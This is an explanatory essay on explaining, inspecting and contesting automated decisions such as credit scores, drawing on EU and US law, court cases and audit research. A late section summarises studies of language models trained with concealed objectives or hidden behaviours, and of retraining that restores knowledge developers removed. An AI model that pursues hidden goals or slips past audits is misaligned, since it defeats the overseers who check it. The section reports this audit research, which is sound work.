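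A single counterfactual explanation can fail to reveal discrimination. A model might still reject an applicant if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. A full check has to cover every combination of suspect features, which means 7 tests for three features and 1,023 for ten. A bank is also unlikely to offer the revealing counterfactual as advice, because people cannot change their race or age. Huang and Grote argue that applicants should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves changing a forbidden feature, even if a smaller change to something else would also have altered the decision.

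The right counterfactual is sometimes not enough to make a case. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. He needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to connect his result to his illness and show that the illness did not affect his work, and he had reports from earlier jobs as evidence of that.

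A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to suffer from chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" gives him grounds to dispute the rating, but only if he knows enough medicine to see them. They therefore suggest giving people a case worker who knows the model and the field and can help them decide what to ask.

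In another of their examples, a bank refuses a mortgage because its file overstates the applicant's debts. A counterfactual explanation might happen to reveal the error, but the bank could show her the file and ask whether it is correct. For this sort of mistake, that limited kind of inspection is easier and more reliable than any explanation.

Queries also have costs. Case workers need salaries, and a bank that reports predictive multiplicity has to train many models and check that each is fair. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that if a decider cannot afford to support challenges, perhaps it should not automate the decision. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

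Applicants could also use the answers to game the model. Someone who learns that a debt ratio of 0.25 will pass might move a debt to a relative for a month, which lowers the ratio without making her more likely to repay. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are better placed to do this, so gaming could deepen inequality over time. A bank can reduce the problem by checking documents, but it cannot easily check everything.

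The bank may worry most that someone could use queries to copy its model. The formula has three weights and perhaps a constant, so four well-chosen queries that returned exact scores would reveal all of it. For example, if raising income by one thousand moves the sum from 1.00 to 1.05, the weight on income is 0.05. For a model this small, a right to query is in effect a right to inspect. Large models and systems that answer only yes or no take far more queries to copy, though applicants could pool their results. Queries can also leak sensitive information. Huang and Grote therefore accept a limit on the number of queries, even though each one removed makes it less likely that an applicant will find the evidence she needs.

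An applicant with query rights would still have to trust that the answers came from the model that refused her, because she could not tell from the answers alone. A bank that wanted to hide something could connect the query page to a different model that returned the same score of 0.73 when she entered her own data but gave better-looking answers to every other query.

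## What the law requires deciders to disclose

A bank that feared lawsuits or copying would probably tell refused applicants very little if it could choose. European and American laws limit that choice, mostly by requiring the bank to give applicants reasons and show them the data it holds on them. If anyone gets access to the model itself, it is usually a regulator or a court.

### The European data protection rules

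The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018 and covers almost any organisation that handles information about people. Four of its articles bear on automated decisions:

- Articles 13 and 14 cover what an organisation must volunteer. When it collects a person's data, or soon after it obtains them from somebody else, it must tell her about any automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22. It must also give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.
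- Article 15 entitles her to the same information on request, along with a copy of her data.
- Article 22 bars decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect her, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or she explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

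None of these articles mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble. Judges use the preamble to interpret the law, but it creates no rights of its own. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore entitled people only to a general description of how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information about the logic was hardly meaningful unless it helped people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. The refused applicant might learn from a general description that the bank considers income, debts and credit history, but not which of them counted against her.

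### When a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who owed this information. The question arose in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had turned down a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to remove entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions and it only supplied information.

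The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how the agency calculates scores.

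As a result, a credit agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 to operate lawfully, and has to answer requests about the logic behind its scores. But whether the ruling applies depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score. It may not cover a bank that seriously weighs the score against payslips and an interview, and an applicant can hardly tell from a refusal letter how much the score mattered.

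### Explaining what the firm actually did

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) did much to settle the older dispute. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic. The firm went to court, pleading trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

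When CK tried to have the 2019 ruling enforced, a court in Vienna asked an expert what the firm would have to hand over. The expert listed CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm had assigned her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

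The CJEU set a different standard, holding that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and the result in their own case. The firm must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court reasoned that the right exists mainly to let people contest the decision, and it refused to accept complexity as an excuse for not explaining.

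The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation could leave the refused loan applicant unaware of the mistake in her file. But the court also pointed out that a separate part of Article 15 entitles people to see their data and check them. If she used both rights, she could find the mistake and start to work out whether it had affected the decision.

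The words "actually applied" may be harder to satisfy than the suggestion about counterfactuals. A firm that relies on an approximation such as LIME could struggle to show that it has described what it actually did. The judges also held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any difference between the favourable result it gave CK and the assessment behind the refusal.

A firm that considers part of the information a trade secret must still give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally ruled out access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. Regulators' staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so they can examine a formula without publishing it.

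The person affected therefore gets an answer, and a forum can inspect the material behind it. But a firm has to hand over secrets only if it claims to have some, so a firm that offers a plausible explanation and claims none could avoid the obligation. The authority can still demand any information it needs for its work, though it has to decide that the case is worth the effort.

### Decisions with a human involved

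Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a firm might avoid it by giving a member of staff a real say. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, passed in 2024, applies more widely. It lets people demand an explanation if an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation, called the deployer, must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Recital 171, as reproduced by Springlex, limits the right to cases where EU law does not already provide it, so a fully automated refusal would mostly still fall under the GDPR.

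It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the AI Act's timetable in July, partly because technical standards and national oversight bodies were late. Under the new dates, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026. Article 86 keeps that date, but legislators postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For credit scoring, hiring and the other uses in the Act's Annex III, those rules start on 2 December 2027.

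A bank could therefore argue that its scoring system does not yet count as high-risk, so Article 86 does not yet apply to it. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists credit scoring, and that legislators could have explicitly postponed Article 86. The bank's argument seems stronger, because the right depends on a classification that has not taken effect, but a court could disagree.

According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), Article 18(8) of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026. If a credit check involves automated processing, the borrower can ask for human intervention and a clear explanation, give her views and request a review of the decision. Because the check only has to involve automated processing, a lender cannot avoid these duties by having an employee approve the result.

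### The fine on Uber

In the largest of the cases here, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making. The European Data Protection Board announced the fine in October 2026 in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The investigation began with complaints that 171 French drivers made through a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

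Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically flagged and suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Suspended drivers could not earn through Uber, and those whose ratings stayed low lost their accounts permanently. The authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions (Article 22) and had not given drivers the information about those decisions that Article 13 requires. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed the fine, and no court has given a final ruling.

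Uber was fined for closing accounts without human review, not for keeping an algorithm secret. Publishing its fraud-detection code would not have brought it into line with Article 22, and neither would having a hurried employee confirm every suspension. In a related case, four drivers challenged Uber's decision to close their accounts for suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of them. Uber had not heard the drivers, or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

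A fine also does not compensate the drivers for what they lost. The GDPR gives people a separate right to compensation, but they have to claim it and prove their losses. They may need data from the company to do that.

### Proposed changes to European access rights

The European Commission has proposed changing both the right of access and the ban on automated decisions, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission presents the package as simplification and estimates that it would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Turki describes a study of what the changes would mean for workers. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, working for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the proposed wording to four workplace cases that had led to enforcement or successful claims.

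In one case, six Uber drivers used access requests to find out how the company's systems affected their work. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of its automated decisions. Under the proposal, an employer could resist such a request by arguing that the worker wanted the data for something other than data protection, such as an employment dispute. But people who have lost work usually want their data to dispute the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU treated the ability to contest an automated decision as the main purpose of the right to information about its logic, so it would be strange to restrict access requests because they are aimed at a lawsuit.

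The other change concerns when an automated decision counts as "necessary" for a contract. At present, if a human could make the decision equally effectively, that can count against the company. Under the proposal, this would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary. Ponce Del Castillo and le Bonniec think the change would have strengthened Uber's position over the closed accounts. This is a prediction by researchers at a trade union institute, and judges might read the new wording narrowly.

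The old rules remain in force for now. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had agreed on their position. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council will now negotiate with the Parliament and the Commission, so the final text may differ from the proposal.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

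American law has required reasons for credit refusals for much longer. A bank's duties come from statutes, since constitutional due process binds government agencies rather than banks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the federal rule that implements it, Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Telling her that her score was too low is not enough. The reasons must be ones the lender actually used, but it can state one as briefly as "length of credit history", without explaining how or why that factor counted against her.

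The official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender choose how to pick the reasons it gives for refusing credit. The lender can comply by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for people who only just passed or the average for all applicants. Suppose people who just pass earn 48,000 on average and have the same debt ratio and recorded credit history as the refused applicant. Compared with them, she falls short only on income, so the bank would give income as the reason. If all applicants average an income of 50,000, a debt ratio of 0.30 and eight years of credit history, comparing her with them would make her credit history the main reason, which might lead her to find the mistake.

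When a lender relies on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a limited right of inspection. The lender must name the bureau, and the applicant can get a free copy of her file and dispute errors in it. In *Data Access and AI Explainability*, Pasquale (2025) distinguishes this kind of right, which he calls data access, from explainability, the right to reasons for a decision, and finds gaps in both. The Act does not require lenders to disclose the data behind many kinds of algorithmic lending. Pasquale imagines a lender that trains its model on 500 facts about each person, including websites visited, groceries bought and music played. The lender also "cleans" the data, for example by deleting a record of 50 visits to a newspaper's website in one day. An applicant who knew only the main reasons for a refusal could not tell what data the lender had collected or altered.

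In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they must give specific reasons even if their technology is too complicated for them to identify those reasons easily. It also told them that they cannot pick the nearest item from a standard checklist if it does not reflect the real reason. Pasquale nevertheless considered guidance on these notices underdeveloped in 2025. The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which the circulars only interpret, so it would remain if the Bureau withdrew them. But withdrawal would give lenders more room to argue about how specific their reasons must be.

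### California and Colorado

Two states will have broader rules from 1 January 2027. California's are regulations under its consumer privacy law. Colorado's come from a 2026 statute, SB 26-189, which replaced an earlier AI law that never took effect. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two, and most of the differences below come from that comparison:

| | California | Colorado |
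|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses above certain revenue or data thresholds | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits |
| Role of the system | Replaces human decision-making | Materially influences the decision |
| Notice before use | Detailed, covering the data, the output and any human role | Brief, with instructions for learning more |
| Information about a decision | On request: the system's logic, its output and how the business used it | After an adverse decision: a plain description, including the system's role |
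| Correction | A general right that these rules do not mention | Wrong facts, but not scores or opinions |
| Human review | An opt-out in advance or an appeal afterwards, with exceptions | Review by a trained person who can override the result |

Most of these disclosure requirements help people get an answer from the organisation and challenge it. California comes closer to allowing inspection by requiring a business to disclose the parameters that produced a person's output, though this is far less than disclosing the model. Colorado's correction right would let the refused applicant correct her credit history from two years to four, but she could not demand a change to the 0.73. The correction would help her only if somebody then reconsidered the application.

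California's rules apply only when a business decides without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A business can avoid the rules by employing such a reviewer. This may be good for applicants, but they would lose the right to learn how the software affected the reviewer.

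Colorado's wider test raises the problem of proving influence. Under interim draft rules published by the state's Department of Law on 6 October 2026, officials would presume that a system influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and reached a matching result. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A reviewer who independently agreed with an accurate system would indeed trigger the presumption, but the organisation could rebut it with evidence that the reviewer had examined the case independently. It seems reasonable to require this evidence from the organisation, which is far better placed than the applicant to keep it.

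Crenshaw also opposes requiring disclosure of a person's score, because a competitor or fraudster might use it to work out the model. As with query rights, that risk is serious mainly for very small models. But a refused applicant would learn from her score how close she came to the threshold.

EPIC, an American privacy group, and two other organisations argued that the draft would still let companies evade responsibility. Colorado's attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but Crenshaw notes that this promise does not bind future enforcement decisions. Crenshaw also expected the final rules to appear only shortly before the law takes effect. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and any duty to follow them.

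### When the firm cannot explain

A legal duty to explain is of limited use if the firm bound by it lacks the facts. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a 2026 analysis by Piernot and Ana Jankov, describes how this happens. A lender may buy its software from one company, which rents a model from a second and runs it on the servers of a third. The lender's logs often record the service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, the settings and the threshold. Suppliers also update models, so a system the lender tested in spring may behave differently by autumn.

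Legislators and judges have handled this differently. In SCHUFA, the CJEU placed duties on the credit agency because it knew how it had produced the score. Article 86 of the AI Act places the duty on the deployer, which has to get what it needs from its suppliers. Colorado's draft would presume that an organisation knows where its vendors got their data, and would require it to name those sources. An organisation that did not hold the relevant personal data would have fifteen days to give the person a list of every third party that did. Crenshaw calls this unworkable for organisations with many suppliers. Complying may be difficult under existing contracts, but a lender that could be penalised for not knowing would have good reason to demand better records before buying its next system.

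### Explanations that comply and don't help

A firm with complete records could still give an explanation that meets its legal duties but is of little use. SmarterArticles calls this the hollow explanation and cites the Polish legal scholar Łukasz Górski, who describes technical explanations as a "regulatory fiction". It also draws on Freiesleben and colleagues' finding that standard explanation methods cannot establish that a particular decision was wrong. These arguments concern what firms could get away with. A study of the letters firms send, and of what people managed to do with them, would be better evidence that the problem is common.

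The criticism applies more strongly to the American credit notice than to the GDPR. A lender can satisfy Regulation B with a few words for each reason, even if the applicant can't use them. The CJEU tied the explanation to the ability to contest a decision, so a European court could reject an explanation that was accurate but didn't help someone contest the decision. Somebody would still have to bring the case, and the court would have to learn that the explanation was inadequate.

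It is even harder for a person to discover that an explanation is false. CK had reason to doubt the score that Dun & Bradstreet gave her, because it indicated very good credit and a phone company had just refused her a contract costing €10 a month. If the firm had sent her an equally inaccurate explanation that was consistent with the refusal, she would probably have believed it.

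## Examining code and records, and proving a rule was followed

Someone who suspects that an explanation is false can try to obtain the calculation itself. In four American disputes of the 2010s, people asked to see the workings of a program that had affected a prison sentence, a job or hours of home care. What they saw ranged from almost nothing to nearly everything, and the amount did not reliably predict what they won.

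### A sentence and a secret score

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge received a report with his scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him high on all three of its scales. The judge cited those ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when refusing probation. Loomis objected that he could not test the scores because the company kept the program's weights secret.

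In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, so in the court's view he could have corrected any wrong answer. But the court ruled that a COMPAS score may not decide whether an offender can live safely in the community. It also required any report that includes a score to warn the judge that the weights are secret, that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggested it might overrate the risk of minority offenders. SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin* records that the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017. No error was found in the calculation because nobody had examined it, and a judge who reads the warnings still can't tell how far to discount the score.

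A defendant who can check his answers but not how they are weighted may find a mistake without knowing whether it matters. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York with no disciplinary infraction in ten years, discovered that an evaluator had answered "yes" to a question about whether he appeared to have notable disciplinary issues. According to Washington Monthly, he compared his form with those of other prisoners and found one that differed only on that question. Another man's score then fell from 8 to 1 when staff changed the same answer. Rodríguez had shown that the mistake was serious without seeing the weights. A member of staff agreed in writing that his answer should change, but the parole board still had the old score at his next hearing, in January 2017. If he had known the weights, he would not have needed to compare forms, but he would still have needed somebody to correct his.

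### Scores that teachers could not reproduce

Houston's school district rated teachers by an estimate of how much they had improved their pupils' test results, compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated these "value-added" scores and kept its method secret even from the district. The district aimed to remove at least 85 per cent of the teachers rated ineffective on these scores.

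Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of their pupils. Their union's expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher, could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that mistakes were possible and that it would not promptly correct them. Changing one teacher's data meant paying SAS to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might alter everyone else's score.

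In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas allowed the teachers' due process claim to go ahead. He relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests after the samples had been destroyed. An appeal court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves, and Smith thought teachers were similarly entitled to test their scores. But he did not order SAS to reveal anything. If a public body's method is too secret for due process, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

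*Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports a settlement reached in October 2017. Under its main term, as announced by the American Federation of Teachers, the district would not dismiss a teacher over a score the teacher could not independently test or challenge. The teachers won this without identifying a single wrong score. They lost their broader argument that the scores were an irrational way to judge teaching, because the constitution lets governments use imprecise methods.

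### Cuts to care in Idaho and Arkansas

In Idaho, inspection did turn up faults. Around 2011, the state's Medicaid programme cut the budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities. Their lawyer, Richard Eppink, told Stanley (2017) in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* that when he asked officials how they arrived at the figures, they said it was a trade secret. He sued, and within weeks the court ordered the officials to disclose the formula.

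The state calculated each person's budget with a spreadsheet. One woman's budget started at $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 because of her age and gained $8,881.87 because of her living situation, with further adjustments for her other needs. The arithmetic looks correct, but the records from which the state had derived these amounts were faulty. One listed a person's budget as $24 million. Of the 3,512 records the state started with, its software could use only 733 because of errors and gaps.

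In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held that the tool was unreliable enough to deprive people of benefits arbitrarily. The state estimated that the tool gave up to 15 per cent of them too little, but officials had never checked the actual number. The judge ordered the state to work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. In a judgment that June, the court declared that anyone may inspect and copy the state's budget models, software and data, except for a publisher's copyrighted test and identifying details.

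The claimants first won back their old budgets temporarily, because the state's letters did not explain the cuts. They later used the experts' findings to win a ruling against the formula itself. Eppink estimated that testing the formula cost about $50,000, which no recipient could have paid alone.

In 2016, Arkansas stopped relying on nurses' judgement to set hours of home care and began using software that sorted people into 23 tiers based on a 286-question assessment, according to the Arkansas Judiciary. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) reports that paid care for Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although his condition had not changed.

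The errors came to light at a federal hearing, where lawyers had the method's designer go through the answers of Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, and rework her case. The state's lawyer then admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation for her. The Markup (2020) reported that the vendor had failed to account properly for diabetes and cerebral palsy, an error that reduced the hours of hundreds of people. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) recounts that Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for the claimants, also found that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be.

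But the courts ruled on notice, not on these errors. The federal judge found that the state had not adequately told recipients about the change, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). In 2018 a state judge barred the method because the agency had not properly described it to the public when adopting it, as the Arkansas Department of Human Services acknowledges on its website. The agency then adopted an emergency rule with the same method, and the state's highest court allowed the rule, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). After *Chenery*, the Securities and Exchange Commission had similarly rewritten its reasons and reached the same result.

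Seeing the calculation was therefore only a step towards a remedy. It mattered most in Idaho, where the judge was willing to rule on the quality of the formula. In Houston, the injury was the teachers' lack of access to the calculation, which they could prove without seeing it.

### What source code leaves out

Inspecting Idaho's source code would not have revealed its bad records. The same is true of any system whose behaviour comes from data, including the bank's scoring program in the refused loan example. The program uses a few lines of code to turn three facts into a score and compare it with 0.80. The weights are in a separate file, so the code is the same whether they are 0.05, −4 and 0.2, which give the applicant 0.73, or 0.07, −4 and 0.1, which give her 0.83. An outsider needs that file to work out her score, and the records of past borrowers to work out why the weights have those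 values.

Code reveals much more when people have written the rule by hand. New York City's medical examiner developed a program for analysing DNA and fought for years to keep the code from defendants. After a federal judge ordered the city to give it to one defendant, his experts quickly found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors, Washington Monthly reported. PredPol, a program that forecasts where crimes will occur, used a method that worked as its designers intended, but the data made its forecasts biased. After the company published a general description of the method, researchers rebuilt it and ran it on police records. They found that it would keep sending officers back to neighbourhoods that were already overrepresented in those records.

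De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, concludes that disclosure makes sense only if it covers every stage, from collecting the data to using the model. For a large neural network, this includes billions of weights that mean nothing to a person reading them one by one.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by using models that people can read in full. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation computed afterwards cannot match a complex model in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the complex model. Where the two differ, the explanation is wrong about what the model does. She also denies that complex models are usually more accurate when the data are a table of meaningful facts,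 such as criminal records.

Her best-known example is a list of rules that she and her colleagues derived by computer from the records of defendants in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
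4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list is right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid got a similar result in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018). A weighted sum of just age and number of prior convictions was right for 66.8 per cent of the Florida defendants, compared with 65.4 per cent for COMPAS.

Loomis had also complained that COMPAS took his sex into account, but he could not find out how much difference it made because the program was secret. With the rule list, he could have seen this at once. His report recorded twelve arrests, so if those count as prior offences, rule 3 would have applied to him regardless of his sex. A 19-year-old man with a clean record would see that the prediction against him was based only on his age and sex, and could ask a court whether that was lawful. The list doesn't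 settle that question, and it doesn't correct for the fact that arrests partly reflect where the police patrol.

Idaho's spreadsheet is a difficult case for Rudin because it was about as readable as a model can be, yet no one could have found its worst fault by reading the spreadsheet alone. Clarity may even make mistakes harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate flat prices with the help of a model. Those who saw a clear model with few features were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much detail to attend to.

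The objection that readable models are less accurate has weakened for tables of data. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (2025), Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven readable models with seven standard ones on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off. Their readable models add up one curve for each feature, so they take more study than a four-line list of rules. Lesia Semenova, Rudin and colleagues offer a reason for the result in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (2023). When outcomes are hard to predict, as reoffending and repayment are, many different models do about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. This is the same predictive multiplicity that makes a single refusal look arbitrary. But no known short list of rules can hold a conversation or identify a face in a photograph, so the argument doesn't apply to the systems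 that are hardest to inspect.

### What auditors gain from the weights

For those systems, the dispute is about how much an auditor needs to see. Stephen Casper and colleagues started the current debate with *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs. If a model fails on one input in a million, an auditor who tries 100,000 at random has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the failure. White-box access, meaning access to the weights and internal computations, lets her calculate which small changes to an input make the model more likely to fail, and use them to guide her search. She can also retrain the model slightly to see whether an ability its developer suppressed comes back.

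Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see the training data, documentation and internal test results. They suggest developers could provide all this through secure connections or supervised visits, without letting anyone copy the weights.

Later experiments support part of the case. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che and colleagues, including Casper, tested language models from which developers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge. They report that retraining could undo even the best removal methods within 16 steps. Such a model might pass every test of its answers, so an auditor without the weights could wrongly certify that the knowledge was gone. The finding matters most for models whose weights might be stolen or published, since people without the weights cannot retrain the model.

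Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. Four teams is a small sample, and it's hard to say how much the weights helped because the training data held strong clues.

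*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, is less encouraging for white-box methods. The researchers built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an automated investigator look for those behaviours using various tools. Tools for examining the models' internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only let it question the models. Some tests, such as retraining, require access to the weights, but for others the auditor's skill at asking questions may matter more.

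### The costs of disclosure

De Laat started from the position that everything should be public but came to reject it, partly for privacy. A model's training data may include the debts or illnesses of thousands of people who have no part in a given dispute.

Another is gaming, and he contrasts lending with websites that rank hotels. A hotelier who learns that cleanliness counts will clean the rooms, which is what guests wanted. A lender's model relies only on indicators of repayment, so an applicant could benefit by moving a debt to a relative for a month. The risk varies a lot between models. Rudin's list, for example, uses age, which people cannot change to get a better result.

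Companies also fear losing trade secrets. The developer of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA mixtures, told courts that showing his source code to defendants could ruin his company. The developer of its main rival, STRmix, shows defendants the code under a protective order that forbids them from passing it on, and claims 54 per cent of the American market. STRmix's developer told Washington Monthly that the business depends more on training and support than on the code. Disclosure might do more harm to a company whose code is its only asset, but courts have reason to ask for evidence before accepting that it would ruin a company.

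Idaho had banned claimants from using a copyrighted test booklet at their hearings because the publisher feared copying. The judge ruled that claimants must be able to use the parts they needed to challenge their scores. To limit the harm from disclosure, he suggested a protective order and access to only the scoring pages and worksheets.

De Laat concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies should see everything. This would deal with most of the harms, but a claimant would then depend on a regulator having the time and expertise to look. In Arkansas, the claimants' own lawyers exposed errors that the agency had missed. In Idaho, officials already knew that many records were bad and that some budgets were too low, but they planned improvements only because the claimants sued.

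### Committing to a rule without revealing it

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposes using cryptography to check a rule that stays secret. The check establishes procedural regularity, meaning that a bank, for example, fixed one rule in advance and applied it to everyone.

Before making any decisions, the bank publishes

c = Commit(w, r),

where w is its weights and threshold and r is a secret random number. The commitment c works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out w from c, and the bank cannot later find different weights that fit the same c. The random number is essential for a small model. If each of three weights could take 1,000 values, an outsider could otherwise try all billion combinations until one produced c.

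When the bank refuses the applicant, it sends her a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the bank knows weights w and a value r that produce c, and that applying w to her data x gives the score 0.73. Her computer checks the proof against c, x and the score. If the bank had used other weights, the check would almost certainly fail.

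For a weighted sum, a simplified version is short enough to follow. Multiply the weights by 100 and express the debt ratio in percentage points, so that the weights become 5, −4 and 20. The bank picks secret random numbers r₁, r₂ and r₃ and publishes a commitment to each weight, using two public numbers, g and h:

C₁ = g⁵·h^r₁, C₂ = g⁻⁴·h^r₂, C₃ = g²⁰·h^r₃.

(All the arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by a very large prime, which is what makes the weights hard to recover.) The applicant raises each commitment to the power of her own figure, which is 40 for income, 35 for debt ratio and 2 for years of credit history, and multiplies the results:

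C₁⁴⁰ · C₂³⁵ · C₃² = g^(200 − 140 + 40) · h^(40r₁ + 35r₂ + 2r₃) = g¹⁰⁰ · h^R.

The bank sends her the numbers 100 and R. She calculates g¹⁰⁰·h^R and confirms that it equals her product. Her sum is therefore 1.00, which gives a score of 0.73. To pass off a different sum, the bank would have to know which power of g equals h, and no existing computer can work that out if g and h were chosen properly.

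A full zero-knowledge proof would hide R too. It could also show that her sum fell below the 1.386 she needed without revealing the sum. A bank that wants to protect its weights would need to keep the sum hidden, because a few applicants who pooled their exact scores could solve for the weights however good the cryptography was.

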